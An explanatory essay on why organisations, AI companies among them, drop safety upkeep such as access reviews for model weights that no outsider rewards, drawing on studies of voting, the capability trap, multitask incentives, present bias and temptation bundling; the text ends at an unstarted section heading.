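# Enforcing safety practices that no one outside rewards: commitment devices and peer monitoring

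## What is an unrewarded safety practice, and why is it dropped?

Organisations that handle dangerous or valuable things do some work only to keep things from going wrong. Nurses clean their hands between patients, mechanics service pumps that still run, and engineers install security updates on machines that nobody has yet attacked. Outsiders reward some of this work, as when a regulator renews a licence or a customer signs a contract because of it. But much of it goes unrewarded, and organisations that sincerely mean to do it often stop.

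An *unrewarded safety practice* lowers risk but brings whoever carries it out no approval, money or legal credit from any external constituency. An *external constituency* is any group outside an organisation whose approval, money or votes it needs, such as customers, investors, regulators, the press or the public. A practice still counts as unrewarded if the only rewards come from inside the organisation, as when a manager thanks the engineer who does the work or the engineer takes pride in it.

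AI companies are a pressing case because much of what restrains them is voluntary. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and treated the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as the one that actually operates on the most capable systems, but judged it the weakest of the six in institutional design. A company can quietly let a voluntary practice lapse without breaking the law or being fined.

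### Routine security upkeep

An unrewarded safety practice imposes a burden now, its benefit is a harm that does not happen, and outsiders cannot see whether anyone is doing it. Routine security upkeep at an AI company fits this description. The company's most valuable secret is its model weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the company's safeguards. Upkeep is dull, repeated work that makes copying harder. In an access review, someone checks the list of accounts that can reach the weights and closes those whose owners no longer need them. In patching, someone installs fixes for known software flaws, which can mean restarting a machine that a colleague is using.

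Everyone in the building can see the drawbacks of closing old accounts. Engineers lose hours they could have spent on the product, and a researcher whose access has lapsed complains. The benefit is that a thief who tries an old account can't get in, but the company will probably never learn that this happened.

A few years without a theft is weak evidence that a company is careful, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of a serious theft is 2 per cent a year with good upkeep and 6 per cent with neglect. After five years, about 90 per cent of careful companies and about 73 per cent of careless ones will have had no theft. Neglect triples the yearly risk, yet most careless companies still have a clean record. A customer choosing between two companies with clean records can tell very little about which one does its access reviews.

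Publishing the results of safety tests on a new model also takes staff time and may also lower risk, but the results appear on a known date under the company's name. Journalists compare them with a rival's, customers cite them in procurement, and a company that publishes nothing has to explain why. The difference in reward comes from this audience and doesn't necessarily reflect how much risk each practice removes.

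A company has its own reasons to prevent the theft of its model, which is a valuable asset, but they are too weak because part of the harm falls on others. This is the *free-rider problem*, in which each member of a group benefits from the others' effort and so contributes too little. Suppose a model stolen from any one of five companies would hurt all five, through new attacks or a loss of public trust. Maintaining its safeguards costs each company 10 units and spares every company, itself included, 4 units of expected loss. The group gains 20 units for every 10 spent, but the company spending the 10 gains only 4, so it does better by skipping the work and hoping the others continue. All five have the same incentive, so none of them does the work. Counting harm to the public would widen the gap between the total benefit and the company's own.

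Two kinds of arrangement might keep such work going without an outside reward. With a *commitment device*, an actor restricts or penalises its own later choices so that it will do what it now intends. An AI company could set every account with access to the weights to expire after ninety days unless someone renews it. Skipping the review would then lock the researchers out, so neglect would have an immediate consequence. *Peer monitoring* is observation, and possibly sanction, by people or firms of the same standing rather than by a superior or the state. Engineers on neighbouring teams could check each other's access lists, or rival companies could inspect one another. Peer monitoring has its own free-rider problem, because watching and complaining take effort that each peer would rather leave to others.

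### Do outsiders reward prevention?

Outsiders may reward prevention more than the argument above suggests. Elections offer a way to check, because votes and public spending are both recorded. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with the vote for the president's party across the country's 3,141 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and contingency plans for earthquakes. They totaled the federal spending in each county over the three years before each election. Their regressions controlled for lasting differences between counties and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, so the estimates rest on changes in a county's spending relative to its usual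 level and to the national trend.

Voters rewarded relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a head, the incumbent party won about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and not statistically different from zero.

The preparedness spending that voters ignored was a worthwhile investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. Counting later years, with a 4 per cent interest rate and 6 per cent yearly depreciation, they put its value at about $15. These are averages over projects that the government chose to fund. The next project in the queue would probably return less, but it could return far less than $15 per dollar and still be worth funding.

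Government spending was consistent with how people voted. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent one cent, or five cents counting grants to fire departments that mostly concerned terrorism. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that the shift was partly a response to criticism that focused on failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

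The reason for the voters' indifference is less clear. They ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which counts against the explanation that credit for a flood barrier goes to whoever holds office when the flood comes. Bigger projects earned no more votes than small ones. Voters did reward relief paid directly to individuals, but collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, earned no more votes than preparedness did. The study therefore shows that voters reward direct payments, and it gives weaker support to the idea that they are averse to prevention itself. The distinction makes little difference for security upkeep, because nobody receives a payment when a theft is prevented.

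Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that the public does care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 per cent said prevention deserved priority and 20 per cent said relief did. Respondents also judged an imaginary governor seeking re-election, who either had or had not raised spending on prevention or on relief. They were told that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending won the governor 3.3 times as much support as raising relief spending.

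The 3.3 surely overstates what prevention would earn in a real campaign, because an imaginary governor is easy to reward when people know only one fact about him or her. Gilens and colleagues also have some evidence from real votes. They found eleven referendums, put to voters by state legislatures between 1990 and 2022, that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums that state legislatures put to voters over a similar period. The sample is small, and proponents may have timed some of the eleven to follow a disaster.

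The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Voters were shown the prevention policy in the survey and on the ballot paper, but in the county data they had to notice it for themselves. Healy and Malhotra could not test whether press coverage explained their result, because they had no measure of coverage. The most likely explanation is that people approve of prevention when they see it but seldom see it. Politicians may add to the problem. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Officials who expect no credit for prevention have little reason to publicize it, so voters are less likely to notice and reward it.

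### What AI companies disclosed about their 2023 pledges

For AI companies, the closest evidence concerns what outsiders can see. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

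*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 52 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for the highest score, 83 per cent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent.

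| Pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Publishing capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 50% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find dangerous behaviour) | 35% |
| Applying AI to society's greatest challenges, and public education | 35% |
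| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

The pledge to secure model weights scored lowest by a wide margin. Its three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Access reviews maintain those limits. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the pledge, and none scored full marks. Only Anthropic gave any sign of having an insider-threat programme.

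These results are limited because Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, not what they did, and a company with excellent defences may have good reason to keep quiet about them. Only the pledge on public reporting committed companies to publish anything. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to guard. Pledges that do not apply to a company also inflate the scores at the top of the table, because companies that make no audio or image models got the points for marking such material by default. The seven that do make them averaged 84 per cent. The data end on 31 December 2024, so they cannot show what any company has disclosed or done since.

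The 17 per cent is therefore good evidence that, for most of these companies, an outsider who wanted to reward careful security in late 2024 could not have told whether there was any, but it is poor evidence that companies leave their weights unguarded. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, which is sensible, since a list of capabilities also serves as advertising.

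They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent compared with 39 per cent for the other ten companies. The scores don't show whether membership encouraged better practice or whether the members scored higher because they were among the largest developers of advanced models, with more to report and more staff to report it.

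### Why organisations drop work they value

Many organisations neglect maintenance that would make them money, even when their managers believe in it, so outsiders' indifference does not fully explain why upkeep lapses. Repenning and Sterman studied this problem for about a decade, with more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), they explain it with a model of how time shifts between two uses.

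People can spend an hour producing things or improving and maintaining the process that produces them. Output is the number of hours spent producing multiplied by what Repenning and Sterman call capability, the process's yield per hour. Maintenance and improvement build capability slowly, while wear and obsolescence reduce it. An extra hour of production raises output once, whereas an hour of improvement raises the yield of every later hour after a delay.

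When output falls short of the target, managers can press people to work harder, and for a time the staff respond with overtime and shorter breaks. When those run out, the only hours left to take are the ones set aside for maintenance. Taking them raises output at once, because machines keep running instead of stopping for servicing, and their condition has not yet worsened. Repenning and Sterman call this interval a grace period. Then capability declines, output falls short again, and managers take more hours from maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this self-reinforcing cycle the *capability trap*.

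The same loop can run the other way. When a process improves, people have spare time, which they can put into further improvement. This rarely happens without help, because improvement looks like failure at first, with fewer hours spent on production and no gain yet.

To see the timing, suppose a team has 100 hours a week and spends 80 on product work and 20 on upkeep. Each hour of product work yields 1 unit, so weekly output is 80. Every month capability falls by 5 per cent and regains 0.0025 for each weekly hour of upkeep, so at 20 hours the loss and the gain cancel out. As a deadline approaches, the manager halves the upkeep. From the sixth month on, the manager takes whatever further hours from upkeep are needed to keep output at 80.

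| Month | Weekly hours of upkeep | Yield per hour of product work | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 20 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.95 | 86 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.91 | 82 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 0.89 | 80 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 0.84 | 80 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 0.81 | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.78 | 78 |

For five months the cut looks like a success, and for the next four, output is no worse than it was before the cut, so the figures would alarm no one. By the tenth month the team does no upkeep at all and still misses the old target. If the manager then restores the full 20 hours, output drops at once to about 62, and a year later it has climbed only to about 70. A manager whom the company judges by the quarter will find that hard to defend. *Present bias*, the extra weight that people give to immediate costs and benefits, would make the early months more tempting still, but a manager can fall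 into this trap without it, because the gain comes first and nobody has measured the drain.

The managers in these cases also misread what they saw. In Repenning and Sterman's illustration, a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each worker and turns up the pressure. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and quietly take the other four from training and process improvement. The manager concludes that the staff had been slacking for all six hours, and so overestimates the effect of pressure threefold. When capability later falls, the manager blames slackness again and presses harder. Workers reinforce the mistake by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". People who rescue failing projects then get promoted, and they tend to favor others like themselves.

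Because the model formalizes an explanation of the cases, its agreement with them is not an independent test. The strongest evidence comes from companies that acted on the theory. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the leaders in its industry, while its plants ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. Its mechanics spent so much time repairing breakdowns that they had none left for preventing them. A team there turned the model into a role-playing game, in which staff ran an imaginary plant and experienced the early losses and later gains of planned maintenance in a few hours. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants that had not. Plants were not randomly assigned to the programme,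 so those that adopted it may have been better run to begin with.

British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, took up the same programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, but the managers kept the programme going because the game had led them to expect the increase. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop a wasteful burning-off of butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years, so neither a lack of knowledge nor a lack of money had been the obstacle. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, suggests that the same mechanism was behind the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis.

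The trap is deeper for security upkeep than for pump maintenance. A neglected pump fails more and more often until somebody counts the failures, whereas a neglected access list slows nobody's work. Protection can disappear entirely without reducing output until the day of a theft, which may never come. Du Pont's staff could learn that maintenance pays because it saves a chemical plant money within a year or two. An AI company that restores its access reviews gets no such confirmation. It also gets no savings from fewer breakdowns to fund the next round of reviews, and reinvesting such savings drove the recovery at the plants that escaped.

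### Rewards for the measurable part of a job

Pay and promotion can lead people to neglect upkeep even when nobody is behind schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when it can measure only some of them. Economists had long known how to set a bonus for a single task, but when a worker has two tasks, a bonus for one also draws attention away from the other.

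In a simple version of their model, an engineer divides working time between features, *t*₁, and upkeep, *t*₂. The burden of this work on the engineer is C(*t*₁ + *t*₂), which depends only on the total time. It is lowest at some total above zero, because most people would rather do some work than none. The employer can measure features but not upkeep, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of features. If α is above zero, moving an hour from upkeep to features raises the engineer's pay without adding to the burden. The engineer therefore moves every hour to features, however small the bonus, and *t*₂ falls to zero. If α is zero, the engineer works the number of hours that minimizes C, has no reason to prefer either task, and is content to divide the time as the employer asks.

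When the unmeasured task is essential, so that features are worth nothing without upkeep, the employer does best to pay a flat wage, even though it can measure features perfectly well. With this result, Holmstrom and Milgrom could explain why strong bonuses are rare in ordinary jobs, which had seemed puzzling, without assuming that output was hard to measure or that workers did not respond to money.

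The result is this stark because of the model's assumptions. Real engineers care about some tasks for their own sake, and an hour spent on one task is not a perfect substitute for an hour spent on another, so a modest bonus will usually reduce upkeep, not end it. The result also depends on one person holding both tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore recommended putting the measurable tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the unmeasurable ones in another, with weak incentives. An AI company follows this advice if it has a separate security staff whom it does not judge by product launches. But it still has to decide how many people to assign to security, and in that decision upkeep again competes with the product.

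The same reasoning applies to whole companies, with customers, investors and journalists in the employer's place and the company in the engineer's. If these outsiders reward published test results but cannot see access reviews, a stronger reward for publishing may draw staff and management attention away from the reviews. Wang and colleagues' scores fit that pattern, with 64 per cent for public reporting and 17 per cent for security of weights, but a measure based on disclosure would favor public reporting whatever the companies were doing in private. Whether the effect is large depends on how much the two kinds of work rely on the same people, which neither study measured.

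### Practices that gain or lose a reward

An unrewarded practice can become a rewarded one. A government can require access reviews and inspect companies for them, so that doing them earns legal credit. An insurer can offer a lower premium to a company that proves its patches are up to date. A company can write a practice into its safety framework, its published policy on which AI risks it tests for and what it will do at stated danger levels. Journalists can then ask whether the company is following it. Voters in Gilens and colleagues' surveys backed prevention once they were told about it, which gives some reason to think that a constituency will reward work it can see.

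Public rankings are the easiest of these tools to set up because they need no statute or contract. Wang and colleagues point to the Corporate Accountability Index, which has scored telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. A later analysis, based on interviews with companies and civil society groups, found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy material. Wang and colleagues' own scores could give campaigners similar material on the White House pledges.

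A ranking can reward only what its compilers can observe, which is often a document. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it had joined a partnership with child-safety organisations, while noting that the encryption on Meta's platform prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. A company that wants a better score on weight security could likewise publish a policy on access reviews. The policy would earn the point, but the compilers still couldn't see whether the company carried out the reviews every quarter.

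## Do people need approval to keep working toward a distant goal?

An engineer who reviews a company's access lists every quarter, where no outsider can see the work, needs some reason to keep going. Wanting to prevent a theft may not be enough, because people often abandon plans whose purpose they still believe in. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's inborn motives for what they imply about future AI, goes further in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), an essay mostly about AI. He argues that people who take the first steps of a long plan are almost always getting a reward at that moment, and that the reward is approval.

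### Byrnes's argument

*Approval reward* is Byrnes's name for the good feeling that comes at once from another person's approval, or from imagining it. He treats it as inborn, like the pleasure of eating when hungry. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other and one seems pleased with the other. It also arises when the other person is absent, so someone working alone can feel proud by picturing what friends or admired people would think. The argument then has four steps:

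1. Something has to motivate a person at the moment of acting.
2. Past experience of a distant result usually can't do this. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class in order to become a doctor in 15 years has never been a doctor, so no earlier reward from medicine can have taught the student to take the class.
3. Approval is available immediately. The student can tell people about the plan, or imagine their admiration, on the first day of class.
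4. Other immediate rewards seldom do this job, so approval is almost always what moves people to take an early step toward a distant goal.

Byrnes concludes that people rarely take an early step toward a distant goal without approval, and that others find it suspicious when someone does. They assume there must be some approval behind it, and if they can't find any, they suspect that they are missing something important or that the person is a schemer.

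Byrnes applies the argument to someone who saves for three months to buy a car. He thinks the saver is probably enjoying the plan already, even though it looks like a sacrifice for a later reward. The saver tells friends about it, or imagines telling them, and the pride outweighs the discomfort of going without. His example of a plan without approval is *earning to give*, taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary to charity. Byrnes says that most people who hear of it assume the donor really wants the money and status. He thinks it has become more common because there is now a community that admires it.

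Byrnes's argument is theoretical, and he offers no experiment or survey to support it. His examples also have other possible explanations. The community that admires earning to give also spreads the idea and shows newcomers how to do it, so the growth of the practice does not show how much admiration contributed. The argument depends most on its fourth step, because many people would accept that long plans need some immediate reward without accepting that this reward is nearly always approval.

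If people do need approval to keep working toward a distant goal, safety practices that no one outside rewards will be hard to establish, because the approval has to come from colleagues, a manager or people the engineer imagines. Without it, few engineers will start. Those who do may puzzle their colleagues, who could mistake their insistence on access reviews for an attempt to control other teams.

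Wanting approval can also keep people from taking a precaution. A commenter on the essay cited Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor whose colleagues scorned his advice to wash their hands. Byrnes replied that he had never meant to praise approval reward, which he thinks also produces blame-avoidance, flattery and competition for status.

He told another reader that the claim applies to the typical person, not to people who are unusually ready to act on their own plans. He puts most successful scientists and company founders in the latter group, and many staff at AI companies may belong to it too.

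### Present bias

Economists have a more general account of why people drop plans, and approval has no special place in it. The standard model before it, which *Temptation* (2024) traces to Paul Samuelson in 1937, shrinks a future benefit by the same factor, δ, for each period of delay. Someone who values the future this way sticks to a plan unless circumstances change. In 1997 David Laibson added a second factor, β, which applies to everything that falls after the present:

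value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit or cost that falls today, u₁ the one that falls tomorrow, and so on. Economists call this *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. When β is below 1, the person has present bias. Tomorrow's effort looks small today because β shrinks it along with everything else in the future. When tomorrow arrives, β no longer shrinks the effort but still shrinks the benefit. This solves the puzzle that *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) describes, in which the plan must have been the best choice at the outset, yet it was later best to abandon it.

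Suppose an access review takes an engineer 6 units of effort and brings 10 units of benefit later. Let β be 0.5 and, for simplicity, δ be 1.

| When the engineer weighs the review | Effort | Later benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 0.5 × −6 = −3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 2 |
| On the day | −6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | −1 |
| On the day, with an immediate reward of 1.5 | −6 + 1.5 = −4.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 |

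The engineer sincerely plans the review and then drops it. Any immediate reward above 1 would be enough for the engineer to do it. Without that reward, the later benefit would have to rise by more than 2, because the engineer counts only half of it. Duckworth et al., reviewing research on self-control, cite evidence that most people wrongly expect to overcome their own self-control problems soon, even while they expect other people's to persist.

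Byrnes's argument is consistent with this formula. Byrnes holds that the deciding immediate reward is usually approval, whereas economists leave the source open. In the formula, a colleague's thanks, good music or a penalty for skipping the review could each be enough. The two views lead to different predictions when the later benefit is large enough. If the review brought 14 units later, it would be worth −6 + 7 = 1 on the day, and the engineer would do it with no immediate reward. On Byrnes's view, that should almost never happen with the early steps of a long plan.

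Someone who puts off a task may be present-biased, overweighting today's effort, or may be sensibly waiting for a day when the task is easier. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that the dates on which people finish tasks can reveal the present-bias parameter β only under technical assumptions about how the task's payoff varies, and it finds no convincing economic reason to make those assumptions in most settings. A record of late access reviews would therefore not show that the engineers were present-biased.

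### Experiments on immediate rewards

Both accounts imply that people persist with what feels good now. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach, 2025) tested this on 2,000 American adults who had made a New Year's resolution. Participants rated how enjoyable, engaging and positive it was to pursue the resolution, and how useful, important and life-changing it was. They then reported how well they had kept it in three more surveys during the year.

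Participants rated their resolutions higher on importance than on enjoyment, by 6.27 to 5.41 on a seven-point scale, but only enjoyment predicted success. People whose enjoyment in January was one standard deviation above average reported about 0.22 standard deviations more success in April. The link was weaker over the next two intervals, at 0.10 and 0.08. For importance, all three figures were within 0.05 of zero and none was statistically significant. Success did not significantly predict later enjoyment, which counts against the idea that people simply come to enjoy whatever they succeed at. However, participants judged their own success, and only 577 of them answered the last survey.

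A smaller study in China gave a similar result. Among 267 adults surveyed before the Chinese New Year and again a month later, the figure was 0.31 for enjoyment and 0.05 for importance. Woolley and her co-authors also used phone step counts to study 439 Americans who wanted to walk more. Those who enjoyed walking one standard deviation more than average took about 1,250 more steps a day. But participants rated their enjoyment after the two weeks, so doing well may have raised their ratings.

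Importance made no difference to success, even though the quasi-hyperbolic formula gives a later benefit some weight, if less than an immediate one. Nearly everyone rated their resolution as important, which makes an effect hard to detect, but enjoyment still predicted success better when Woolley and colleagues adjusted the Chinese data to give both ratings the same spread. Importance seems to matter earlier, when people choose a goal. In a follow-up survey, 90 per cent said they would set a resolution because it mattered in the long run. In another, 400 people tended to pick importance over enjoyment as what would keep someone to a healthy diet. Managers who share that belief will try to sustain access reviews by reminding engineers how much is at stake, but these results suggest the reminders will do little.

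Only an experiment can show that enjoyment causes persistence. The same researchers had people download an app that rates the healthiness of food and cosmetics. They described it to a random half as a game and to the rest as a source of useful information. In the final sample of 763 people, the game group scanned an average of 11.6 products over the next 24 hours and the information group scanned 9.2, a small difference of 0.21 standard deviations.

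Earlier work supports this. Woolley and Fishbach (2017) found in *Immediate Rewards Predict Adherence to Long-Term Goals* that enjoyment predicted persistence and delayed benefits did not, both in the resolutions of 96 people over two months and in single sessions of studying and exercise. Woolley describes a gym experiment in *Focus On Right Now, Not The Distant Future, To Stay Motivated* in which people told to pick a fun exercise did more repetitions.

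These studies support the claim that long-term effort depends on immediate rewards, but they provide much less evidence about approval, which none of the ratings measured directly. A "positive experience" could include pride at the thought of others watching. Even the app experiment does not separate approval from other immediate rewards, because the game's description suggested that users quiz their friends.

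### Temptation bundling

A better test would use a reward that clearly isn't approval. Milkman, Minson and Volpp (2014), in *Holding the Hunger Games Hostage at the Gym*, used gripping audiobooks. They tested *temptation bundling*, in which people allow themselves a guilty pleasure only while doing something worthwhile. They randomly divided 226 members of a university gym, most of them undergraduates, into three groups. One group could listen to four novels of their choice only at the gym, on players that stayed in a locker there. They advised a second group, who had the novels on their own players, to listen only while exercising. The control group received a $25 bookshop voucher.

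In the first week, the control group averaged 0.94 visits. People with locked-up novels made 0.48 more visits, an increase of 51 per cent. Those who had to enforce the rule themselves made 0.27 more, or 29 per cent, though that difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.09). All three groups got the same encouragement to exercise and weekly emails, so the researchers' approval cannot explain the gap. The novels had the same effect as a reward above 1 in the worked example.

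The effect did not last. The advantage of the locked-up novels shrank by about 0.07 visits each week, and at that rate an advantage of 0.48 visits would disappear in seven weeks. It fell most sharply around the Thanksgiving holiday, when the gym closed. At the end, 61 per cent of participants were willing to pay to have a new player locked in the gym, so many people recognised that they needed an immediate reward to help them.

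A much larger trial found a smaller effect that lasted longer. *Teaching temptation bundling to boost exercise* (Kirgios, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) reports on 6,792 people in a four-week exercise programme. Some received an audiobook and encouragement to save it for workouts, some only the audiobook, and some neither. The audiobook with encouragement raised the chance of exercising in a given week by 10 to 14 per cent and the number of workouts by 10 to 12 per cent, during the programme and for up to 17 weeks afterwards. The encouragement added only a little to the effect of the audiobook alone, perhaps because people who get an audiobook from an exercise programme can guess that it is meant for workouts.

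The two trials show that a pleasure with no social content can keep people at a task whose benefit comes later. Security upkeep has few such pleasures, although a team could save a good lunch or a favourite podcast for the afternoon of the access review. Neither trial shows that approval is unimportant, because participants had already joined a gym or an exercise programme, and Byrnes could say that approval got them that far.

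### If-then plans

Some techniques add no reward. In an *if-then plan*, which psychologists call an implementation intention, a person decides in advance on a cue and a response: "If it is nine o'clock on the first Monday of the quarter, then I will open the access list." In a 2006 meta-analysis, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that people who made such plans were more likely to reach their goal than people who only had the goal.

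Neither account explains this result well. An if-then plan leaves the engineer's sum at −1, and nobody has to approve of the plan or even know about it. The usual explanation is that the cue starts the action before the person reconsiders it, or reminds someone who would have forgotten. Some lapses that look like a lack of motivation are therefore failures to start. But if-then plans only help people carry out goals they already have. A plan to review access on Monday morning won't motivate an engineer who sees no point in access reviews. Byrnes's account could still explain why people want to pursue a goal.

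### Approval, conscience, habit or interest?

People also keep at unpleasant tasks in private, with no audiobook and no explicit plan. Byrnes explains much of this by imagined approval. The psychiatrist George Ainslie offers a different explanation in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He argues that a reward's value rises steeply as it gets closer, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + k × delay), where k measures impatience. This causes the same reversals as β. People defend themselves against these reversals with *personal rules*, treating today's choice as a precedent. For a smoker, lighting one cigarette today is evidence about whether they will smoke tomorrow, so the decision also involves future cigarettes.

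In the engineer's example, today's review by itself is worth −1. But suppose the engineer believes that skipping today means skipping the next review too. Viewed from today, the next review is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, so keeping the rule is worth −1 + 2 = 1. One future review is enough to change the decision, and more would strengthen it. This calculation doesn't depend on anyone else's approval. The engineer keeps the rule because breaking it risks losing confidence in his or her own future conduct. Ainslie compares this to playing solitaire, where cheating is easy but makes the win worthless. The rule is vulnerable to exceptions, because an engineer who can believe that this quarter is a special case can take the time off without seeming to break it.

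Byrnes could reply that the satisfaction of keeping a rule is itself imagined approval. This resembles an idea in Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), which one of Byrnes's readers raised. Smith held that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and that they judge themselves as an imaginary impartial spectator would. Someone who does this might stick to a practice that every real colleague dislikes. But on Byrnes's account, the spectator is based on friends and admired people, so it should change when they do.

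The explanations can therefore come apart, at least in principle, if something changes while the person keeps working:

| If the person persists because of | The work should lapse when |
|---|---|
| Imagined approval | friends and admired people stop valuing it |
| Conscience, or a personal rule | the person finds a convincing excuse for an exception |
| Habit | a holiday or a new routine removes the usual cue |
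| Interest | the task becomes dull |

Some evidence suggests that people keep going out of habit. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, paid people to go to a gym several times in one month and found that attendance stayed higher after the payments ended, but only among people who had not been regular visitors before. The sharp drop over Thanksgiving in the audiobook trial also looks like a broken habit. However, people could have come to enjoy exercise or take pride in it during their month at the gym, and neither trial can rule this out.

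Experiments that change the imagined audience would test Byrnes's claim more directly. A researcher could ask one group to picture a mentor who values careful maintenance and another to picture one who values speed, then count how many people in each group finish a dull task alone. One of Byrnes's commenters recalled doing something similar, though a single recollection is weak evidence. After deliberately replacing the people whose approval mattered with a fictional character, the commenter began to feel proud of self-interested acts that had never brought pride before.

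### Objections from Byrnes's readers

Several readers thought that the concept explains too much. One wrote that if approval reward can account for saving up for a car, it can be stretched to cover much behaviour that other drives explain better, and that it is hard to say what it predicts that a rival theory does not. Another replied that social reward is a standard finding in behavioural neuroscience, and that the question is how much of what people do depends on it. That reply supports the drive's existence but not Byrnes's "almost always", which is a claim about how much behaviour depends on it.

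Others named rewards that Byrnes seemed to have left out. One listed curiosity, beauty, playfulness and the satisfaction of being good at something. Another argued that saving feels pleasant because the saver is making progress, whether or not anybody approves, citing elderly parents who took up exercise only partly to please their child. Byrnes replied that approval reward is one of many dozens of inborn drives, and that others can also produce plans. A hungry person may feel embarrassed about driving out to buy food but do it anyway, in spite of approval reward.

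This reply gives up any suggestion that planning requires approval, and leaves a claim about frequency that only data could settle. But the example shows why Byrnes might be right about long plans. Hunger can sustain an hour-long errand, but a plan that takes 15 years needs a reward that is available on most days, such as imagined approval.

Another objection was that people might learn to seek approval rather than be born wanting it. They may find that pleasing their community benefits them in an unpredictable world, so even tipping at a restaurant they will never revisit is a sensible habit. Byrnes answered that concern for approval appears early in life and persists even when people know that nothing else depends on it. He added that, as a general rule, people want to do something either because a reward has regularly followed it within about a second or because they are consciously thinking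 of the result it will bring.

Under the second half of Byrnes's rule, an engineer who vividly imagines a theft while closing an old account can be motivated by that alone, without the prospect of approval. It is hard to keep a theft in mind on a busy afternoon, but a prompt at the right moment, such as a short description of a real break-in at the top of the review form, might be enough.

### What an organisation would have to supply

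If Byrnes is right, access reviews will continue only if someone in the company whose opinion the engineers value notices the work and shows pleasure in it, early and often. Byrnes suggests that people become more willing to act on unusual plans when they learn that others admire that willingness. A company could likewise praise thoroughness as a trait, so that engineers can feel proud of checks no one will ever look at. Hiring matters too, because new staff already imagine certain people approving or disapproving of their work.

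If he is wrong, the company can sustain the reviews without approval. It can set a date and a cue for each review, keep the routine unbroken until it becomes a habit, make the task less tedious, or penalize skipping it. These measures don't depend on an admired manager staying in the job. Approval, like the bonuses in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, can also draw effort toward the work that others notice.

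The evidence suggests that people don't necessarily need approval to keep working toward a distant goal. Audiobooks and if-then plans both helped people without adding approval, though the gains in the audiobook trials were modest or short-lived. However, the people in these studies had chosen their own goals, unlike an engineer whose employer assigns an access review, and none had to keep up a task for years with no sign that it was working. A company could test what its own staff need by giving all teams a fixed date and a prompt, and giving some of them a respected colleague who also reads and comments on each review. It could then compare how many reviews each group had completed after a year.

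## Do milestones and progress reports keep people going?

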